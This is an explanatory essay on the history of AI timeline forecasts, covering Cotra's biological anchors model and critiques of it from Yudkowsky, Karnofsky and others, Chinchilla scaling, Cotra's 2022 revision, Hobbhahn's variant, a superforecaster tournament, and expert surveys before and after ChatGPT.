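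Cotra thought forecasts like Moravec's left out the computation needed for training, which her report adds. Yudkowsky thought this correction missed a deeper problem. In 1988, programmers wrote chess programs by hand and nobody could train a neural network more than a few layers deep, so Moravec could not have known that AI developers would one day use vastly more computation to train a system than to run it. Cotra had updated the calculation for the methods of 2020, but Yudkowsky argued that the next change in methods could make her version just as irrelevant.

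Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware, but they have no good measure of people's knowledge and know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of it requires. An error about either is enough to ruin the forecast.

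Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

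Karnofsky replied, in a passage Alexander quotes, that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if it had similar evidence behind it. AI performance would have to rise steadily with power use, and AI systems would have to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions. The disagreement is partly testable, because the analogy with watts becomes weaker the more reliably ability rises with compute across different tasks and designs. But even a perfectly regular trend would not show that AI reaches human level at the amount of compute estimated from the brain.

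Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI in 2010 or 2020. He argued that most people at the time would have said it was nowhere near, so Moravec's dates looked good by comparison to anyone who expected TAI within a few decades. But TAI had not arrived by 2021, so he was judging one forecast by another.

### Old methods with more compute

Cotra's model does allow for better methods, by letting the compute requirement halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could stand in for new inventions, and argued that it implied something plainly false about the past. Fifteen years of halving at that rate would cut the requirement by a factor of 32 to about 180, and he used a figure of around 50. Researchers with the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times its compute, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind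 program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with 8 to 16 times its compute.

The best replies were comments on his essay, many of which Alexander reprints. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Some improvements in software also depend on hardware, because more hardware lets researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only at large scale.

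Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every method has a range of compute over which adding more helps, and that extra compute beyond that range is mostly wasted. On this view, old and new methods perform fairly similarly at the small scales the old ones were designed for, and the main advantage of a new method is that it can use much more compute. An example from Yudkowsky's own essay fits this view. The winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to get a better result by putting the same effort into one large model.

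Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, said that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have given the team an advantage of a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But Christiano added that nobody could reach the standard of 2015 just by running the 1995 algorithms on more hardware, which makes software far more important.

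The study behind Cotra's rate measured how much less compute new methods need to reach an old level of performance. Yudkowsky asks how much compute old methods would need to reach a new level, and no amount may be enough. This difference explains much of the disagreement. Cotra's training requirement is the second kind of quantity, because it is the compute needed to reach TAI with 2020 methods. She recognised the danger and assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low. Anyone who thinks 2020 methods would soon have hit a limit should assign a much higher probability.

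### Which way a new method would move the date

Yudkowsky also believed that Cotra's dates were too late, because knowledge accumulates and developers look for the cheapest way to reach a goal. If brute force would not be affordable until 2050, they would have three decades to find a better method. He did not think anyone would ever train a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters the way Cotra described.

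Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that if brute force would work, the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, so the calculation is informative after all. If brute force would not work, the true date could be later than 2050 as easily as earlier. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates his claim into two. He holds that the biological method gives very little information about the date, and he expects AGI sooner for other reasons.

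He then offered an argument for people who insist on using biology. In 1960, someone with unlimited compute but no idea how to build a mind would have had to rerun evolution, which would have taken perhaps 10⁴³ operations. He recalled this figure inexactly from an internet forecast of about 2006. Modern training methods had since brought the required computation about ten orders of magnitude closer to that of a single brain, and further discoveries would probably reduce it further. He did not base his own view on this argument, and called it "a clever argument".

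Alexander pointed out that the history was awkward for Yudkowsky, who used Moravec's failure against a forecast he considered too late, even though Moravec had predicted AI too early. The most recent change of method had also increased the compute that AI required, because it introduced enormous training runs. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a replacement for deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier decades had seen more changes of approach because the field was making less progress.

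### Karnofsky's bounds

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published shortly before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky had accepted several of the criticisms. He thought it very unlikely that developers would create TAI in one giant run of trial and error. He expected AI to become useful at narrow tasks first, attract money and produce data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of systems could automate enough research to transform the economy. He also contrasted Cotra's calculation, which leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature.

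He still thought it useful for setting rough limits. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt once. They would also have had forty years to find better algorithms and collect data. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had done.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
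|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

These probabilities depend partly on judgement. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought a claim this large carried a burden of proof.

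Yudkowsky replied that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a model with exactly GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the ability he imagined for a future GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar to GPT, with decades of improvements, would probably be enough. Developers could test this within a few years by training larger models, but they also change their designs and training methods as they scale up, which makes the results harder to interpret.

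The bounds are much harder to test, because both TAI in 2030 and no TAI by 2070 would be consistent with them. They are mainly evidence against the view that TAI this century is a fantasy, and are of little use for choosing between 2035 and 2055. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett doubted that even a complete beginner should become much more certain after reading an estimate that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

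### The evolution anchor

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, but Karnofsky's claim about 2100 relies heavily on it. Alexander's account of her worm calculation uses a tenth as many animals as hers and ten times as much computation per animal, so it reaches the same total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. He thought this figure was too rough to be worth correcting, but acceptable as an extreme upper limit.

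Several critics denied that it was an upper limit. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere pointed out that the sum covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. He suggested two comparisons: the video game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which needs about 4 × 10¹³.

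*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, calculates how much compute this would add. Running either simulation for a billion years takes between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. But the *Minecraft* figure is for a computer that serves one player. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms needed surroundings of that quality, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. A blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP even at an unrealistically low one FLOP per atom per second. The added compute depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be, which nobody knows.

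Jennifer Lin raised a different problem in *Biological anchors external review*. She argued that evolution searched through possible brains, but nobody can specify an equivalent set of computer designs that is small enough to search and contains a general intelligence. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she also thought the necessary breakthroughs might take much longer than thirty years.

Earth may also have been unusually lucky, because people can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve only on a planet where it did. The researcher Ege Erdil estimated that allowing for this could multiply the requirement by up to a million, but it might also make no difference. In the model he used, very unlikely steps tend to be evenly spaced through a planet's history, which would put the latest one about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last 10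 million years, they were probably not one of those steps.

Other critics thought the evolution anchor was far too high, because evolution has no foresight and was not directed at producing intelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reduced its weight to 3% because evolutionary search is so inefficient.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to base the estimate on energy instead of worms. Erdil had already estimated how much computation the Earth's energy could support. The planet's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the budget by that minimum gives 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because real systems are much less efficient than the minimum and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. Over a billion years, that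 left 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain or the whole body instead of the physical minimum. Either one probably gets more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight produced. Their upper limits were about 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were much lower, at about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

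The brain's efficiency alone cannot explain such low limits. A 20-watt brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, and at that rate a billion years of the Earth's energy would be enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The rest of the reduction would have to come from estimates of how much energy never went into computation, which are about as uncertain as estimates of the number of worms. The energy method also does not settle how much computation it would take to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt had set out to estimate that amount, but gave up after about twenty hours.

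They doubted the whole exercise and wrote that the conversion from energy to FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed". Cotra's worms do 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so training GPT-4 took as much compute as about two seconds of evolution, and they found it hard to take the comparison seriously after seeing what GPT-4 could do. In any case, lowering the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP would hardly move Cotra's median, because the anchor carries only a tenth of the total weight and compute grows by that factor in less than two years at the early growth rate in her model.

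### Continued hardware progress

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought that most of the report's detail was irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the critique, the model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, somebody can eventually afford any amount of computation, even as much as was done over the whole of evolution.

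In a simplified version of Cotra's model, the forecast depends heavily on falling compute prices. She expected the largest budget to reach about $420 billion in 2050. If a dollar still bought only 10¹⁷ FLOP, as in 2020, that budget would buy 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even with all the algorithmic progress she allowed for, only the median of the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, would be affordable. This would still be true in 2100. If prices kept falling until 2030 and then stopped, the short-horizon anchor's median would also be affordable by 2050, bringing the combined weight to 25%, compared with 65% in her own projection.

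One reason to expect a slowdown was the rising cost of chip factories. A reader who replied to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted that this cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, when annual world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost 1% of world output by the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080.

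Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's calculation is still useful to a reader who accepts them. But a slowdown in chips is much more likely than a meteor, and even a partial one would make the forecast date later. His better point is that the objection fails if AI arrives before hardware progress ends. Nostalgebraist had also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one study of image classifiers and had spent less time on that forecast than on any other input. In 2026 Alexander judged that this remark mattered more than the main objection.

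### Platt's law and Alexander's verdict

The remaining objection was that Cotra's date was suspiciously conventional. The writer Charles Platt had proposed, half-jokingly, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fit this rule, and he suspected that her inputs were uncertain enough to let her arrive at a date that felt reasonable.

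Past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely. Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 both forecast dates 22 years away. Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and Alexander reports that it did not match the law. The line matched better after Barnett excluded all dates beyond 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

Alexander was also uneasy that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 even though their compute requirements differed so much. Fast growth in compute explains much of this. The short- and medium-horizon medians differ by a factor of 3,000, but compute that grows 2.6-fold a year covers that difference in a little over eight years. Alexander also tried his own inputs, giving more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the genome anchor, assuming slower economic growth and much lower spending,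 and making algorithms improve faster and chips more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset others.

To illustrate Yudkowsky's case, Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year when ships become as large as the Moon. Alexander chose the numbers so that the answer came out as 2052. The scientist's mistake is to measure size when the obstacle is inventing the rocket. Unlike size, computation can partly replace understanding. With enough of it, a program could play Go by checking every possible game, and people who did not know how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution.

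Two arguments persuaded Alexander that the report deserved some weight. Christiano had compared natural and human-made devices and usually found them only a few orders of magnitude apart, and Shulman had argued plausibly that new methods appear once there is enough compute to develop them. Alexander's praise was still modest, and he wrote, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it." Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in the 2040s and researchers in surveys expected it in the 2060s, so a date in the 2050s was roughly what he already believed.

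Alexander found it harder to decide whether to move towards Yudkowsky, who deliberately gave no probabilities and said only that his median seemed to fall "well before 2050". He compared this to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it.

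## 2022 and 2023: language models bring the first large revisions

### Chinchilla and the brain-sized model

In March 2022, a month after Alexander's review, DeepMind researchers reported that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. They compared two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on almost every test.

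The blogger Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, explains the formula behind this result. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token, and the formula splits the loss into three parts:

**loss = model error + data error + error that no model can avoid**

More parameters reduce the model error, and more text reduces the data error. The values fitted by DeepMind's researchers give Gopher a model error of 0.05 and a data error of 0.25, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which added 0.03 to the loss, but its extra training text removed 0.09. Dynomight warns that the formula was fitted to fairly small models and may fail for much larger ones, although it had held up well so far.

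Cotra's model assumed that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. DeepMind's researchers found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For her brain-sized model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the old rule gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. At 20 per parameter, the model would need 6 × 10¹⁵, roughly ten times as many, and training compute would also rise roughly tenfold. If affordable compute grows 2.6-fold a year, this moves the forecast about 2.4 years later.

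Readers found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should delay TAI. The old method still works, so a developer aiming for a given level of performance can only gain from a better one. The forecast date moves later only if the forecaster fixes the model's size first, as Cotra did, and assumes that the brain's size suits the amount of experience it gets. But the brain may have evolved to be larger to make up for scarce data, since a person can't get twice as much data without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. In that case, a smaller network trained on more text could do as well. But a larger network learns more from each example, and quick learning may be much of what people mean by general intelligence.

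The result also drew attention to the supply of text. Nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available, but a brain-sized model trained in Chinchilla's proportions would need nearly 2,000 times as many. Developers could add audio and video, or train less efficiently, with more compute and less data.

### A surprise in mathematics

In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, to be about 13% in mid-2022 and to reach about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, scored 50% in June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecasters had expected 57%, and Chinchilla scored over 67%. *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI?*, a 2022 forum post, singled out Minerva and argued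 that people were bringing their AGI dates forward almost entirely because of language models.

The 2020 model included almost no predictions about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so it was hard to incorporate these scores. Cotra compared the problem to asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for that purpose for millennia. The scores are most relevant to the effective horizon length. Minerva learned by predicting one token at a time, with immediate feedback, yet it could solve problems that take many steps. That favours the short-horizon anchor only somewhat, because a research project takes months, far longer than the minutes a good student needs for a competition problem.

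### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra published new probabilities in August 2022, about two years after she finished most of the work on her report.

| TAI by | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% (model) | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% to 18% | 35% |
| 2040 | not stated | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The report had given 18% for 2036, but in 2022 she recalled the figure as about 15%. Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54, so what she had seen and worked out since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. For 2050, the factor was only 1.5. Her distribution also narrowed. Her probability had previously climbed from 10% to 60% between 2032 and 2064, and it now did so between 2026 and 2050.

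She gave seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because that would quickly lead to systems that automate the rest. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the lower bar reduced both the model size and the effective horizon length required.

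Her second reason also shortened the horizon. She no longer thought the first transformative models would need meta-learning, her main reason in 2020 for expecting long trials, though she had seen little evidence that it was starting to take less compute. A model that writes code for AI experiments can stay close to its training data, which includes a huge amount of code. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program itself, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never reaches the published paper.

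Third, Cotra gave substantial weight to a new anchor for a GPT-style model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor averaged about 32 subjective seconds per data point, compared with about one for a language model. By her formula, training therefore takes 1/32 as much compute, a reduction equivalent to about four years at that anchor's growth rate. She still expected developers to train such a model further after it had learned to predict text, but thought this would add little compute. A reader of the 2020 draft had already put all the weight on the short-horizon anchor in a slightly altered copy of the model and got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before.

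The 2020 model had also treated chip prices, algorithms and spending as simple trends. Cotra now expected hardware and algorithms to improve faster than those trends, because profitable AI products would attract more research money and early AI systems would do some of the research.

The next two reasons counted for less. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but this made her only a little more confident because she had already given an 80% chance that scaled-up 2020 methods would be enough. The benchmark results surprised her, but she did not know how much they should change her forecast.

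Finally, she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. A newer chip was about 2.5 times better than the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, these meant that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had estimated. This correction brings the date forward by more than two years and roughly cancels the effect of Chinchilla.

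Chinchilla was one of her reasons for later dates. Another was that companies had made surprisingly little commercial use of language models. She had expected personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Technology shares had also fallen sharply, which made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 a little less likely. She thought the reasons for earlier dates were much stronger.

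She still did not expect anyone to stumble on a key insight that would suddenly make AI general. She gave about a 15% chance that TAI would cost less than $10 billion to train, and a similar chance that it would be trained by a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies.

One reader questioned the first reason because it assumes that a shortage of human labour holds AI research back. The record scores on MATH and MMLU came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and enormous amounts of compute. Automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. If compute is the main limit, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up progress by much less than tenfold.

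Other readers noticed that the probabilities rose unevenly, by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on large training runs was growing quickly from a low level but could not continue to for long. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a run and would find it hard to keep increasing the amount. But nobody knows when spending will slow down, and spreading the slowdown over many possible years would give a smoother curve. The 10% chance by 2026 also did not fit the slow rise from 2026 to 2030, and she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028.

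Cotra called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and listed her possible biases. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, so she had a motive to revise her dates too little. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She also spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow.

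### Hobbhahn's version of the model

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn keeps the structure of Cotra's 2020 model and changes its inputs. He gives an adjusted model, a more aggressive one, and his own forecast, which allows for things the model leaves out.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Adjusted model | Aggressive model | Hobbhahn's own forecast |
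|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | about a third | a tenth | about 60% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

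He thought algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, partly because language models seemed to be progressing faster than the image classifiers she had relied on. Her estimate also left out much of the software that gets more out of chips, such as compilers and programming libraries, even though a billion-dollar industry was working on it. AI was also starting to contribute to these improvements, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

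His change to the brain comparison probably mattered more. Hobbhahn suspected that brains have to be larger to make up for learning from little data, one experience at a time, while a language model can read far more. He therefore lowered the model's computation from ten times the brain's to about a third of it, a factor of roughly 30. In Cotra's formula a smaller model also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so the total for the neural-network anchors falls by a factor of about 500, which brings the forecast forward by around six years. Cotra interpreted the comparison between brains and Chinchilla the opposite way in her update, and neither of them had a measurement that could settle it.

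Hobbhahn also thought Cotra had been too quick to rule out amounts of compute close to those already in use. He did not expect GPT-5 to be transformative, but considered it possible. His aggressive model gave about a 15% chance that TAI could be trained before 2025 by scaling up existing language models about tenfold, with some extra engineering.

He considered even his adjusted model overconfident, because it treats the rates at which prices and algorithms improve as fixed when they are uncertain and can change. Wars, pandemics and economic crises could also cause delays. For these reasons his own forecast was later and more spread out than the adjusted model's, with 30 years between the 10% and 75% dates. The same gap was 53 years in Cotra's model, because it gave more weight to very large compute requirements. All these dates refer to when somebody could train the system. He guessed that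 building it and putting it to use could take up to four more years.

### The forecasting tournament

While Cotra and Hobbhahn were moving their dates earlier, a much larger group gave far lower probabilities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on AI, biological and nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

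The superforecasters did not give a median year for TAI, but in a survey at the end, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%. The survey's threshold for TAI was growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year. Cotra's definition, in which output doubles every two and a half years, requires annual growth of about 32%, so the superforecasters doubted even a much milder change. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree.

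Some of these answers contradict each other. The superforecasters put the chance of more than 15% growth at 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but the superforecasters clearly thought TAI this century very unlikely.

Three of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimate of the training requirement.

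| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| That cost doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability by 2030 | about 8% | about 3% |
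| Probability by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |
| Probability by 2100 | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending made the biggest difference. If the largest run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, compared with $420 billion in the simplified version of Cotra's model. If chips also improve more slowly, that run would use 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times less than in the simplified version. The probability for 2050 falls by only a little more than half, because the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, which makes up for some of the lost compute.

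Cotra had estimated spending from what technology companies could afford and how much of it they would spend if they expected a transformative result. Many of the tournament's forecasters instead multiplied the cost of recent runs by a modest amount. They argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Others expected competition between rich companies to increase spending.

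Low values for spending, high values for chip prices and similarly cautious figures for algorithms move the median beyond 2100. The opposite choices give about 2065. None of the questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. Tournament forecasters predicted a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed in 2022 for the discounts that large companies get. The question about algorithms covered only image classifiers and the years to 2030, and Hadshar extended the forecast rate to the rest of the century.

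The tournament also included no question about how much compute TAI would require, and Kokotajlo objected that this input matters most. With a distribution he considered reasonable and Cotra's other numbers, he got a median around 2030. Someone who accepts Cotra's training requirement can therefore learn from the exercise that slow spending could delay TAI by forty years, but it is of little use to anyone who thinks the requirement is nearly within reach. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, roughly nine times their own figure, so they evidently did not believe that TAI would follow once somebody could afford the compute.

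### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament ended. Its developers had trained a language model to predict text and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. This resembled the route Cotra had described for her new anchor, in which most of the compute goes into text prediction and a little into making the model useful.

ChatGPT's popularity also weakened one of her reasons for later dates, since language models now had an obvious market. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. This supported the 2020 model's assumption that spending would keep rising quickly and was evidence against the tournament's forecast that it would barely grow.

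GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Epoch AI estimated that training it in 2022 had cost about $50 million, more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024. But Cotra had expected somebody to complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021, so known spending was lower than she had forecast. The comparison is less certain because she had allowed for companies keeping their most expensive runs secret.

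GPT-4 was mixed evidence about how much training compute TAI would require. It could write working programs and answer questions in many professional fields after about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, hundreds of times less than the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest in Cotra's model. This made the low anchors more plausible than they had looked in 2020. But GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so that amount of compute was not enough with the methods of 2022. People who had assigned some probability to TAI at this level of compute had to shift it to higher levels.

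In December 2023 Hobbhahn revised his median for AGI again, to 2030 or earlier, and he considered even his aggressive model too cautious. He had also changed his mind about chips, the one input on which he had been more pessimistic than Cotra. His earlier figures measured calculations at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use, and chips had improved much faster at the lower precision. He attributed the revision both to new models and to Kokotajlo, whose arguments had persuaded him several times and whose predictions so far seemed to match events more closely than his own.

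### What AI researchers answered before and after ChatGPT

Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023, about a year after it. The first survey invited researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences, and about 740 of them (17%) responded. The second had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues.

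Both rounds asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about full automation of labor.

| Even chance of | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2060 | 2047 | 38 years | 24 years |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2164 | 2116 | 142 years | 93 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) originally gave 2059 for HLMI, which small data corrections later changed to 2060. That was only one year earlier than the 2016 survey's date of 2061. The 2023 survey, a little over a year later, gave 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 date. Grace and colleagues found no sign that adding more publication venues had much effect on the answers. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years tend to forecast later dates, but even their 2023 forecast implied a shorter wait for HLMI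 than the combined 2022 forecast.

The timing makes ChatGPT a likely part of the explanation for the change, though the surveys cannot show that it was a cause. Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large revision.

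In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, and the resulting dates were 69 years apart. Besides the differences in wording and order, respondents may have thought occupations involved more physical work. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. But such a wide gap between similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think about.

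That makes either date weak evidence about when AI will reach human level. The change between rounds is better evidence because the wording of the questions stayed the same. The expected wait fell by a similar proportion on both questions, about 37% for tasks and 35% for occupations. The occupation forecast still put full automation in the next century.

Respondents also had little time to think. AI Impacts told those taking its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the whole questionnaire would take about 15 minutes. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked their forecasts for particular tasks and found that they had given future dates for things AI had already done. For example, a program had beaten top professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 did not expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

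Questions about tasks that AI had already done may have confused respondents who assumed the survey would ask only about unsolved problems. Alexander therefore looked at five tasks that AI had not done at the time of the survey but that ChatGPT could do three months later. Respondents had expected AI to need four to ten years to do them.

He also compared the 2016 and 2022 answers. If respondents had fixed dates in mind, those dates should have stayed about the same unless they learned something new. If they named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, the dates should have moved six years later. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two.

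## 2023: compute models that let AI speed up AI research

In Cotra's 2020 model, chips and algorithms improve at preset rates, even in years when AI could already be doing much of the research on both. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a draft report he released in January 2023. He mainly wanted to know how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of people's mental work to doing all of it, but his model also gives a date for AGI.

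### The requirement and the gap

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could *readily* automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that employers could make the necessary changes within a year. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and at 100% it could replace all human mental work. The model estimates when AI could do this work, which may be years before employers allow it to.

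His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. This is about ten times the middle of Cotra's distribution, because he considered AGI harder to reach than TAI. He guessed that training AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude less, but he thought the gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude.

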